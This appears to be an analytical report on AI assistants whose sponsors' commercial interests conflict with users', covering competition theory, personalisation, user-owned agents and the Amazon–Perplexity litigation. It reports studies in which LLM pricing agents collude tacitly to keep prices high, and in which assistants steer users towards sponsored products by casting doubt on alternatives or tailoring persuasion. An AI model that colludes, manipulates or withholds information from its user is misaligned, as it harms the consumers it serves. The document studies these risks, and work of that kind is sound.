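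When the user picks between assistants from the vendor and the insurer that care only about sales, she scores 1.0 in every equilibrium. Suppose instead that her employer picks, pays for the treatment, and wants to spend as little as possible. The insurer can then win the contract by offering an assistant that tells the user nothing about the treatment, so that she declines it. The vendor can't win the contract back, because any assistant that sold the treatment would cost the employer money. The user therefore never buys the treatment and scores 0.7 in every equilibrium, although the two sponsors compete just as hard.

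A more generous employer would protect her. If it gave more than half its weight to her making the right decision and the rest to avoiding purchases, a treatment she needed would be worth more to the employer than the treatment cost, so the employer would prefer an honest assistant.

Real employers probably fall on both sides of that line. Oracle advertises two aims for its benefits analyst, informing employees and cutting costs, and these conflict whenever a well-informed employee would choose more expensive care. A hospital that picks an assistant for its patients may prefer one that sends them to its own clinics. The user can consult another assistant on her own phone, but that assistant may not have her claims history or the terms of her plan.

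### Advice without commitment

The guarantee also assumes that sponsors keep to the rules they have chosen. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that today's models have fixed weights, are expensive to train, and retain little memory between sessions. They concede that cheap talk may become more relevant as assistants remember more and change over time.

Losing commitment can eliminate all the benefit of competition. When the vendor and the insurer each give 60% of their weight to commerce and 40% to the user's score, their market is perfectly aligned, and she scores 1.0 with commitment. Without commitment, the vendor wants her to buy and the insurer wants her to decline, whether or not she needs the treatment.

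Suppose each assistant can send her one message. Whether or not she needs the treatment, the sponsors can choose from the same messages and she responds to them in the same way. One sponsor also always wants the opposite of the other. In equilibrium, she must therefore buy equally often in both cases. She learns nothing useful from the advice, so she does best to decline every time and scores 0.7.

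If the two sponsors gave only half their weight to commerce, neither would gain by lying, and honest advice would again be possible. With commitment, a small concern for the user was enough as long as the sponsors' commercial interests cancelled out. Without commitment, at least one sponsor has to care enough about the user to tell the truth even when it would lose a sale or a claim by doing so.

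Fixed weights are also a weaker commitment than they appear. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), language models set prices for competing sellers. Models that were given the full price history, including their rivals' prices, and set one price each period could keep prices above the competitive level. Models that were given summaries of their own profits, and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, moved towards the competitive level when they faced one another. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the underlying model will miss part of what determines the outcome. An insurer could similarly change its assistant's advice without retraining it, by changing which plans or claims the assistant is given. The insurer could also run an honest assistant during a trial and rewrite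 its instructions after the user signs up.

A sponsor that expects to advise a user for years has some reason to keep its word, because she may leave if she catches it misleading her. But a long relationship also gives rival sponsors time to learn not to compete.

### Sponsors that cooperate

Collusion between sponsors does not always make their advice worse. In the example with three drug companies and equal bonuses, a cartel would want the patient to have the drug that is best for her. If one company's bonus were 0.6 and the others' stayed at 0.3, competition would still protect her from harm. But a cartel whose members could compensate one another would maximise the unweighted sum of their payoffs, so it would favour that company's drug even if it were up to 0.1 worse for her.

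Sponsors can also cooperate without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. For example, two sellers might share the users equally and profit only from their own assistants' sales. While both use the biased rule, each sells to 30 users in 100 every year. If one becomes slightly more honest, it sells to almost 60 in 100 for a year. If its rival then responds with complete honesty, each sells to 15 in 100 every year from then on. Both sellers will keep the biased rule if they value next year's sales at least two thirds as much as this year's. With five sellers, the threshold rises to eight ninths, because each has a smaller share to lose and more to gain by becoming slightly more honest than the others.

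Language models can learn this kind of restraint when they set prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which models reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude. When the researchers planted worries about a price war in the models' reasoning, prices rose further. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues varied the sellers' instructions, telling a "patient" model to maximise profit over a long period and a "short-sighted" one to maximise it over a short period.

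| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

These results suggest that collusion may not survive in a varied market with many sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives less reason for optimism. It tested four sellers using cheap models from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing sellers. The figure was 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT captured none of it, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and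 drove customers away.

Mixed markets were, on average, no less collusive than markets with a single model, but the market with one model from each company was less collusive. Keppo and colleagues found much weaker collusion among four sellers, possibly in part because they used a DeepSeek model in their main experiments.

These experiments did not involve advice, and collusion over advice may be harder to sustain. A seller can see a rival's price cut at once but may take months to notice that a rival's assistant has become more honest. The secrecy that stops a user from comparing assistants also makes it harder for sponsors to police one another. The drop from 22% to 7% when one seller had less data is consistent with this.

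A shared intermediary can remove that difficulty. Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, study firms that independently choose a marketing agent, a price and a commission. In one equilibrium, the firms pay a shared agent a commission and set the same prices and marketing as they would if they cooperated perfectly. An agent that earns commissions from rival firms has a stake in their combined profit, so it gains nothing by helping one undercut another. A company that ran assistants for several competing insurers, or sold advertising to all of them, could play the same role even if the insurers never spoke to each other.

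Sponsors at different stages of a sale can reinforce each other too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates shopping platforms that learn which products to rank highly and sellers that learn how to describe them. Each side exploits known biases in the AI systems that shop for consumers. The platform puts a product where the bias is strongest, and the seller's description makes the most of that position. Together they do more than twice the harm they would if their strategies worked independently. They can do this without an agreement, so competition authorities would have none to find.

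Sponsors can also cooperate by pooling data. Bhaskar and colleagues study principals who each give the same agent a separate task and cannot see how hard the agent works. If the principals share their results and write one joint contract, even two identical principals can earn up to nearly n times as much as they would separately, where n is the number of actions the agent can choose from. With many identical principals, each result is like another sample of the agent's behaviour, so the principals can detect slacking and induce the effort they want for very little pay. An employer and an insurer that combined their data on a user's exercise, prescriptions and bills might also need to offer her much smaller rewards.

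Limits on cooperation may not prevent this. Pooling brings little benefit if each principal's payment can vary with the others' results by only a small fixed amount. But if the payment can vary by even a small percentage, the gain can be almost as large as with full cooperation. This result does not cover sponsors that want the agent to choose different plans, because the agent has a separate action for each principal in the model.

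### Can sponsors find the equilibrium?

The guarantee describes a market in equilibrium, and sponsors may be unable to find one. With a single sponsor, linear programming finds the best disclosure rule quickly. Hossain and colleagues prove that with two sponsors whose assistants the user consults together, finding one sponsor's best reply to the other, or even a close approximation, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. Each message from the rival's assistant leaves the user with a different belief, so the sponsor has to design one rule that works across many possible beliefs.

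Finding an equilibrium is also hard. If the user is sometimes indifferent between her best actions, the problem can be PPAD-hard, which puts it among problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. This can happen with only two sponsors, two possible states and four actions, if the assistants have many possible messages.

Collina and colleagues cite these results and say future work should prioritize protocols that do not depend on "computationally implausible behavior." But the hardness results concern the worst cases, and some games, such as the buy-or-not example, are easy enough to solve by hand. The sponsors' problem is also simpler when the user picks only one assistant, because the sponsors no longer have to allow for how their messages combine.

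In that version of the game, the proof requires only that no sponsor would gain by switching to the loyal rule, so each sponsor has to evaluate one alternative instead of searching through all of them for its best rule. If some sponsors could gain from that switch, but none by more than η, the user's loss is still at most 2ε + η.

The company does have to think of that alternative, know what the user wants well enough to build it, and predict that she will switch. A company that improves its assistant through small adjustments may never try anything so different. Hossain and colleagues tested the stability of the local equilibria they found only against changes of at most 0.005 in the probability of sending each message, so a sponsor might still have gained from a larger change.

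## Does tailoring an assistant to each user help or harm her?

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina and colleagues prove that tailoring assistants to individual users can protect those users when sponsors compete, and that users can do far worse when everyone gets the same assistant. This is surprising because tailoring seems to make manipulation easier. For example, an insurer's assistant that remembers past conversations could recommend an expensive treatment to one member and not mention it to another.

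### One rule for each user, or one for all

The paper compares two games. In the personalised game, each sponsor commits to a separate disclosure rule for each user, and each user sees only the rules meant for her. Chatbots with accounts and memory work roughly this way. In the anonymous game, each sponsor commits to a single rule for everyone, as a company does when it releases a model that anyone can download. In both games, each user picks one assistant and relies on it.

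Sponsors now care about several users at once, so market alignment has to cover all of them. Let v_j be sponsor j's objective, u_i user i's benefit, a_i her action and y the facts. The weak condition has two parts:

v_j ≈ λ_j1 F_j1(a_1, y) + … + λ_jn F_jn(a_n, y) + c_j

u_i ≈ w_1i F_1i(a_i, y) + … + w_ki F_ki(a_i, y) + c_i

The first line splits each sponsor's objective into a separate interest in each user. F_ji measures how much sponsor j likes what user i does, and λ_ji measures how much that user matters to the sponsor. The split fails if the value of one user's choice depends on what other users do, as when a broker's commission jumps at its hundredth enrolment. The second line applies the balance from the single-user theorem to each user in turn. No weight can be negative. The largest error is ε_P in the first line and ε_U in the second.

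The strong condition requires each sponsor to want some weighted total of the users' own benefits:

v_j ≈ λ_j1 u_1(a_1, y) + … + λ_jn u_n(a_n, y) + c_j

Such a sponsor may care more about some users than others, but it has no separate commercial aim. The three drug companies whose bonuses cancel out meet the weak condition exactly but fail the strong one, because each still prefers to sell its own drug.

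### Why tailoring splits the competition

Under the weak condition, every user in every equilibrium of the personalised game loses at most

2ε_U + 2ε_P μ_i

against her benchmark, where μ_i is the sum of w_ji/λ_ji over the sponsors with a positive w_ji. (The benchmark is a loyal assistant with only the information that the sponsors share.) If the sponsors' objectives split exactly, ε_P is zero and the bound is the same as for a single user. Otherwise, the guarantee is weaker for users who matter little to the sponsors.

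Suppose one user were losing more than this. Any sponsor could offer her the loyal rule without changing its rules for anyone else. She would switch and no other user would be affected, so the sponsor would gain or lose only through her. The single-user proof shows that at least one sponsor would gain. The guarantee holds as long as some group of sponsors meets the condition, even if other companies enter the market, whatever their goals.

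### A market that tells everyone nothing

If an assistant must follow the same rule for every user, its sponsor cannot inform one user without informing the others. In a concrete version of Collina and colleagues' counterexample, two users, Ana and Ruth, have the same illness, and only one of 20 treatments works. The right treatment is worth 1 to each of them, no treatment 0.1 and a wrong treatment 0. Neither knows which treatment is right, and a guess is worth only 0.05 on average, so without advice both go untreated.

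Two companies know the answer. The first runs Ana's hospital and insures Ruth, while the second runs Ruth's hospital and insures Ana. Each company gets 1/3 if its hospital patient takes the right treatment and 2/3 if its insured member goes untreated. The weak condition holds exactly, because Ana's benefit equals what the first company wants from her plus 0.1 times what the second wants from her. The same holds for Ruth with the companies reversed.

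If both companies say nothing, each gets 2/3. If the first company's assistant named the treatment, the company would gain 1/3 from Ana but lose 2/3 from Ruth, who would use the same assistant. A vague hint would be no better, since any advice that makes Ana more likely to act does the same for Ruth. The second company is in the same position, so silence is an equilibrium. Each woman then gets 0.1, although a loyal assistant would have given her 1. With more treatments to choose from, the example works even if going untreated is worth almost nothing.

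Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here, because neither company can undo what the other reveals. So the theorem shows that an anonymous market can fail, not that it must. But both companies prefer the equilibrium in which neither reveals anything.

If the companies can tailor their assistants, silence is no longer stable:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Neither names the treatment | 2/3 | 2/3 |
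| Only the first tells its patient, Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second tells its patient, Ruth | 0 | 1 |
| Both tell their patients | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each company does better by telling its own patient, whatever the other does. Both women then get 1, and both companies end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the users. This result depends on the conversations being private. If Ana passed everything she learned to Ruth, the companies would again have reason to say nothing.

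### New users and the strong condition

New users can disrupt an anonymous market that has been working well. Collina and colleagues give an example with one sponsor and one user, who can choose either of two equally likely answers or do nothing. The right answer is worth 1 to her, and doing nothing is worth 2/3. The sponsor's objective is half her benefit, so its assistant tells her the right answer.

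A second user then arrives with the same needs, and the sponsor wants this newcomer to do nothing. The sponsor now gets 1/4 if the first user is right, 1/6 if the first user does nothing, and 1/2 if the newcomer does nothing. It gets 1/4 by telling both users the answer and 2/3 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The first user's benefit falls from 1 to 2/3, though nothing about her has changed. In the personalised game, existing users keep the same guarantee when a newcomer arrives, even if the newcomer has none.

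The strong condition protects users in the anonymous game if each assistant can pass on everything it knows. Each user then loses at most 2ε/λ*, where ε is the error in the condition and λ* is the largest weight that any sponsor gives her. An assistant that cannot pass on everything can begin by asking who the user is, which takes one round of conversation. Under the strong condition, she has no reason to lie, because the assistant follows the rule that is best for the user she says she is. In the hospital example, asking would not help the companies, because Ruth would claim to be Ana.

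To see how demanding the two conditions are, Collina and colleagues returned to the OpinionQA survey data, replacing individual users with groups such as liberals and conservatives. Combinations of models again fitted better than the best single model. Errors were roughly 40% larger under the strong condition than under the weak one (30% to 40% in the detailed results), although the two errors measure fit to different things.

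Coverage is the more serious difficulty. With one model, 1/λ* for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Even at 7, an error of 0.05 would permit a loss of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two models reduced 1/λ* by orders of magnitude. The test also favors the weak condition, because the researchers defined each model's objective as an average over groups, which guaranteed that it split exactly.

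### The parallel with prices

Collina and colleagues compare their result to one about prices. Thisse and Vives (1988), in *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy*, studied two competing sellers that can each charge everyone the same price or set a price for each customer. In the only equilibrium, both sellers set individual prices, though both may earn more with uniform prices.

Suppose two insurers have the same costs, and one's plan is worth $300 a year more to a customer than its rival's. With individual prices, the rival can cut its price to her to cost without giving anyone else a discount, so her preferred insurer can charge her at most $300 above cost. With a single price for everyone, the rival would hesitate to cut so far, because it would give up its profit on customers who already prefer its plan.

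Later work qualifies this. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1989), in *Spatial Price Policies Reconsidered*, let customers differ in taste as well as in distance from the sellers. Customers did best when each seller charged one price with delivery included, and worst when they paid a uniform factory price plus delivery. Individual prices came in between, so whether they help customers depends on what they replace. *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, a later paper that reuses Thisse and Vives's title, adds that uniform pricing can also be an equilibrium if the sellers set their prices in a different order and customers' willingness to pay is low.

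### A sponsor with no rival

Without a rival, an assistant's ability to tailor its advice works against the user. In the buy-or-not example, 30 users in 100 need the treatment, and an ordinary user buys if she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she needs it. Suppose half of all users are more cautious and buy only at 75%. A lone vendor that must use one rule for everybody does best by satisfying the cautious users. It recommends the treatment to 40 users in 100, of whom 30 need it. Ordinary users then make the right decision in 90 cases out of 100, compared with 70 without advice.

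A vendor that can tell the two groups apart keeps this rule for the cautious users and gives its weaker recommendation to 60 in 100 of the others. Sales rise from 40% to 50%, and the ordinary users go back to making 70 right decisions in 100 because they no longer benefit from the other group's caution.

A monopolist that knew exactly what each customer would pay could charge her that amount and leave her with no gain from the purchase. With rougher data, customers can gain or lose. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) works out when a monopolist's prices and sales are enough to show which happened. According to *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Dubé and Misra found that personalised pricing in real markets raised profits substantially, with ambiguous effects on consumers. The same paper points out that an assistant that shops faithfully for its user behaves as she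 would, so its behaviour can give sellers a new source of data on how much she is willing to pay.

Personal data can also distort advice when there is no sponsor. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or emails of invented users and asked them for recommendations. For identical requests, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended health insurance that cost $284 a month more, on average, to wealthy users than to poorer ones. That may be reasonable, since wealthier people might prefer fuller cover. But when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, which is harder to defend. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

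### How much does tailoring add to persuasion?

The best-known evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions with a human or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew details such as an opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent came to agree with it more were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such details. But that comparison mixes the effect of the details with the effect of debating GPT-4 instead of a person. The paper's *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the odds were 49% higher when GPT-4 had the details than when it didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, so the study doesn't establish that tailoring helped.

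A much larger study found a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no tailoring method they tried added as much as 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

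Tailoring can even make an assistant less persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment with 407 people in which an assistant argued against experts' budget for a fictional flood barrier. When the assistant explained its arguments through the user's job or hobbies, it reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than a plain version did. Adding a warm tone made up most of the difference. Decisions did not detectably differ between versions. In each one, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

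By contrast, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that tailoring had a large effect on decisions. The 240 participants ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that favoured a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to the user's circumstances and values, the proportion who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking doubled. Matching the AI's style to the user's personality had no reliable effect. Participants did not rate the tailored AI as more trustworthy or more correct, so a company that monitored only its users' ratings would have missed the change.

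One possible explanation is that personal facts help most when they bear on the choice. An investor's circumstances affect which shares suit her, whereas a hobby has nothing to do with a flood budget. If so, the small effects in politics may be a poor guide to how tailoring affects an employee choosing health cover, because her circumstances, like the investor's, affect which option suits her.

Only one of these experiments involved a sponsor. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When an ordinary search page listed sponsored titles first, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when an assistant was told to promote them. The assistants tailored their descriptions of sponsored books 65 percentage points more often than those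 of other books. Heavier tailoring was associated with an increase of about 12 points in the chance of choosing a sponsored book. The association was stronger for raising doubts about the other books (21 points) and for describing them flatly (19 points). The models decided when to use each tactic, so these associations do not establish that the tactics changed people's choices. The experiment did not include a rival sponsor's assistant, which could have answered the doubts about the other books.

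### When tailoring works for the user

Rivals can protect a user from tailored advice only if they can tailor theirs too. An insurer has its members' claims history, and a competitor usually doesn't. If the rivals know nothing about whether the user needs the treatment, a loyal assistant limited to shared information could get her only 0.7, the same score she gets without advice. The theorem then guarantees her no more than that. Users may be able to narrow this information gap themselves. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes a small trial in which 15 people downloaded their own records from companies such as Amazon and Google and had AI agents use them for recommendations.

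The sponsors' interests also have to balance for each user separately. Suppose a vendor profits only from treating well-insured patients, while an insurer wants nobody treated. If the vendor's assistant follows the same rule for every patient, a poorly insured patient can learn from advice designed for profitable customers that she needs treatment. If the vendor can tailor its assistant to each patient, neither the vendor nor the insurer has a reason to tell her.

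Finally, every user has to be willing and able to switch. Suppose ten sellers each profit only from sales through their own assistants and can either be honest or use the biased rule, and 60% of users would leave a biased assistant for an honest one. If each seller must treat all its users alike, it sells more by being honest. A seller that turned biased would keep only 40 of every 100 users and make 24 sales instead of 30. With tailoring, each seller can be honest with the users who would leave and biased with the rest, which brings it 42 sales per 100 users. The 40% who never switch lose the protection that more careful users had given them. Tailoring also makes it harder for a user to become careful, because she can no longer judge how an assistant will treat her by whether it is honest with her friends.

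## Which technical and market changes shift control to the user?

### An assistant of her own

A user who pays for and controls her own assistant does not have to rely on competition between sponsors to keep it honest. In the three-plan example, a shared assistant with a welfare weight of 0.5 left her with $400 a year. Her own assistant would get her $1,000, or $1,100 if the sponsors could still bid for her choice, because they would have to pay her instead of the company. Before its fee, her own assistant is therefore worth $600 or $700 a year more to her than the shared one.

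Kapoor and colleagues call such a system an agent advocate and contrast it with "platform agents", which large internet companies control. An advocate would run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could browse a platform for her and bring back what she wants without the tracking or advertisements. Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to use open-weight models, because a company that sells access to a closed model can change its strategy. They also want governments to provide affordable computing power, because they expect that home devices won't be powerful enough to run a good advocate for some time.

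They concede that a company that builds advocates has the same profit motive as a platform and may later turn its product into a platform agent. Open weights reduce this danger, because a dissatisfied user can take the same model to another supplier. But no one yet knows how to guarantee that an assistant is loyal, and open weights do little to solve that problem.

An assistant with no sponsor can still misunderstand its user. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) proposes a "representative agent" that models a person's preferences, goals and values and checks whether other AI systems are acting in that person's interest. It would also have to determine when to decide for the user and when to ask. For example, if it misjudges each health plan's value to the user by at most $100, the plan it picks is at most $200 worse than the best one. CIP wants to measure such errors and has begun by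 testing how well language models predict the survey answers of demographic groups, using its own surveys of people in 70 countries. This is still far from predicting one person's choices, because a model can predict a group's average answer while misjudging most of its members.

Her assistant can help her even if it knows less than the sponsors do. As with the independent nurse in the buy-or-not example, the vendor's recommendation must be strong enough to convince her even when her assistant disagrees. If her assistant is right 70% of the time, the vendor can recommend the treatment to only about 43 users in 100, 13 of them wrongly. She then makes the right choice in 87 cases out of 100, compared with 70 without her assistant.

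Oddly, an assistant that was right 80% of the time would help her less. Its disagreement would be so hard to overcome that the vendor would do better to focus on convincing about one user in six and let the other users' assistants decide. She would then be right in 80 cases out of 100. This assumes the vendor knows how accurate her assistant is and adjusts its rule accordingly.

### The computing-power objection

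In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) argues that corporations and states will have more powerful AI representatives than individuals will. Someone who sues a large corporation today may face better lawyers, but she can sometimes outsmart them because they are still human. If she runs a cheap model and the corporation runs the best one with far more computing time, Kulveit expects her to lose. A corporation's assistants can also share information and plans, whereas individual users' assistants have different goals and may fail to act together. Kulveit accepts that personal assistants would help somewhat, but thinks people also need institutions that protect their power, such as a state committed to doing so.

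In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, run in December 2025, 69 employees each got $100 and let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Without telling the participants, Anthropic also did a parallel run in which some of them had its strongest model at the time and others had its smallest. Those with the stronger model got better deals, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, those with the weaker one did not notice.

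The disadvantage of having a weaker model may be modest. In the simulated sales of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with a weaker model than the seller's paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose model matched it. An employee who overpaid by 2% on the average worker's share of a family premium would lose about $150 a year, compared with the $600 she loses to a disloyal assistant in the three-plan example. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) concludes that a more capable model does not necessarily win more for the buyer, because GPT-5.2 tended to strike balanced deals that left more for the seller. Such deals cost the buyer money she did not ask her assistant to give up.

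How much computing power matters depends on the task. When an employee chooses from a list of plans with fixed terms, an assistant that can work out which one suits her gains nothing from ten times the computing power. Under persuasion theory, a lone vendor in the buy-or-not example can sell to at most 60 users in 100 if they reason correctly, however much computing power it has. A user's assistant has to reason well enough to hold the vendor to that limit, but it does not need as much computing power as the vendor.

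The objection still holds where the user has to bargain, or where a company knows things about her that she does not. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their assistants to deal only with equally capable assistants, which might discourage an arms race. But an employee cannot easily refuse to deal with her own insurer if its assistant is more capable than hers.

### When everybody has a loyal assistant

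Users could all end up worse off than necessary even if each had a capable and loyal assistant, because each assistant's actions also affect other users. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) study this problem in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, each person hands her decisions to one machine, and the machines then play a game with one another.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car alone on the motorway gets a payoff of 6, and one alone on the seafront gets 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the seafront. Suppose each passenger's payoffs are identical to their car's. The motorway is then better for each car whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), so both take it and both passengers get 3. If one car had taken the seafront,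 the average would have been 4.

Sourbut and colleagues measure two qualities of each machine. Alignment is how closely its preferences match its user's, once both are on a common scale. Capability is how much of the attainable benefit it secures, given what the other machines do. The researchers prove that even if every machine is perfect on both measures, the users' total loss can be arbitrarily large in the game's only equilibrium. Good outcomes also require the machines to cooperate, which depends on how far their goals conflict and how well they can coordinate.

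Health plans can produce the same kind of loss. If loyal assistants move every healthy employee from a generous plan to a cheap one, the generous plan is left with the sickest members, and its premium rises. Each assistant gave good advice, and no sponsor steered anyone. Assistants that could make binding agreements might avoid such losses, but sellers' assistants could use such agreements to collude. In the model, each machine also serves exactly one person, so the model does not describe a shared assistant.

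### May a platform shut her assistant out?

An assistant that removes advertisements costs platforms money, which gives them a reason to block it. If a platform allows only its own assistant, nobody on that platform can switch to a more honest one.

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon was developing its own shopping assistants, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping and for refusing to stop. A district judge granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the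 judge found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, so on this reasoning the customers' permission was not enough. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the injunction about a week later.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction blocking Perplexity's shopping assistant, Comet. The hacking laws Amazon invoked apply to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, so those servers never contact Amazon's directly (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). An assistant that runs entirely on its maker's servers might be treated differently.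 On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The court warned in its opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

The victory is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the court declined to set general rules for AI agents. According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon soon relied on those terms. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, and told shoppers that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Both moves rest on contract law. A user who brings her own assistant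 may therefore be in breach of contract even if hacking law allows it.

Some of Amazon's objections go beyond self-interest. It says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says the assistant cannot see passwords. In comments following McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman says that website operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic but will claim more than they need.

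Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking users' assistants, and perhaps to make platforms offer an interface for authorised ones. Each assistant would carry a credential that lists its capabilities and names someone accountable for its actions. Common protocols would let assistants from different makers communicate, and clearing houses would guard their transactions against fraud and manipulation. These rules would address Amazon's complaint about anonymous assistants, but Amazon could still block an assistant that ignores its advertisements unless the regulator also banned blocking on commercial grounds.

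### Portable memory

A user may be free to leave an assistant and still stay because it has years of her conversations. Kapoor and colleagues expect such an assistant to give much better service than a new one, which would make it harder to leave than an ordinary website.

Switching costs weaken the protection that competition gives the user. If changing assistants would cost her $300 in effort and poorer advice, a sponsor could let its assistant leave her up to $300 worse off without losing her to a loyal rival. In the selection theorem, the limit on her loss becomes the larger of the switching cost and 2ε, where ε is the market's alignment error. If portable memory cut the switching cost to $50, a rival could win her over by fixing much smaller problems.

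Portable data also improves what a rival can offer. If a user can pass her claims history to any assistant she chooses, her insurer's rivals learn what only the insurer knew. This raises the benchmark based on shared information from 0.7 to 1 in the buy-or-not example.

Kapoor and colleagues want governments to apply existing data-portability rules to AI assistants from the start. A list of claims or purchases is fairly easy to move. It is harder to move what an assistant has learned about its user, because this may exist only as a long history of conversations or as notes that another company's model interprets differently. A useful export would need the original records, the notes and a common format for both. It would also give more parties access to the user's medical history, and a biased seller could use the exported data to work out which users are easiest to mislead.

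### Try one or ask several?

A user who can choose freely might test several assistants and then rely on one, or keep several and compare their answers each time. The selection theorem covers the first approach, but its bound assumes she can tell which assistant would serve her best, and finding that out takes a surprisingly large trial.

Suppose she tests three assistants on cases with known right answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, all three measured scores will be within τ of the true ones with a probability of at least 95% if the number of cases is at least

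ln(120)/(2τ²).

With τ = 0.05, the trial takes 958 cases, and the assistant with the best measured score is at most 0.1 worse than the best of the three. With τ = 0.1, it takes 240 cases, but the gap could be as large as 0.2. An employee who chooses one plan a year cannot run such a trial. A consumer organisation could run one on behalf of thousands of people, but it would have to repeat the trial regularly in case a sponsor changed its assistant.

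Comparing answers requires no trial, but it takes the user more time at every decision and gives her a weaker guarantee. When she compares answers, the market-alignment bound holds only if a single loyal assistant could tell her enough to identify her best option. Sponsors also have less reason to be honest if she will listen to their rivals anyway, as in the earlier example of two vendors that nearly always want the same thing.

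Comparing assistants works best when their sponsors have opposed interests and can prove what they say, because one of them then gains by exposing what the other leaves out. For a rare and expensive decision, such as choosing a health plan, an hour with two opposed assistants is probably a better use of the user's time than any trial she could run. For everyday shopping, it makes more sense to rely on someone else's test results and use one assistant.

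### Adding the missing interest

Both procedures depend on which sponsors are in the market. A regulator could check whether the available assistants together cover the user's objective. An auditor would list the options and a large sample of users' situations, then estimate what each combination is worth to the user and to each sponsor. The auditor would then find the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimize the largest error in the market-alignment formula. A computer can solve this linear programming problem quickly, even with thousands of cases. The options with the largest errors indicate which interest is missing.

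In the earlier drug example, three companies each get a bonus of 0.3 from their own drug, and nobody sponsors the cheap generic. The table gives the result of adding a fourth sponsor:

| Fourth sponsor | Smallest error | Patient's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| A second seller of one of the branded drugs | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| An insurer that gains 0.3 when the doctor prescribes the generic | 0 | 0 |

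The second seller makes no difference because its objective duplicates one already in the market, so the two sellers of the same drug share the weight that one of them had before. The insurer adds a bonus for the only drug that lacked one, and with equal weights every drug then gets the same bonus of 0.075.

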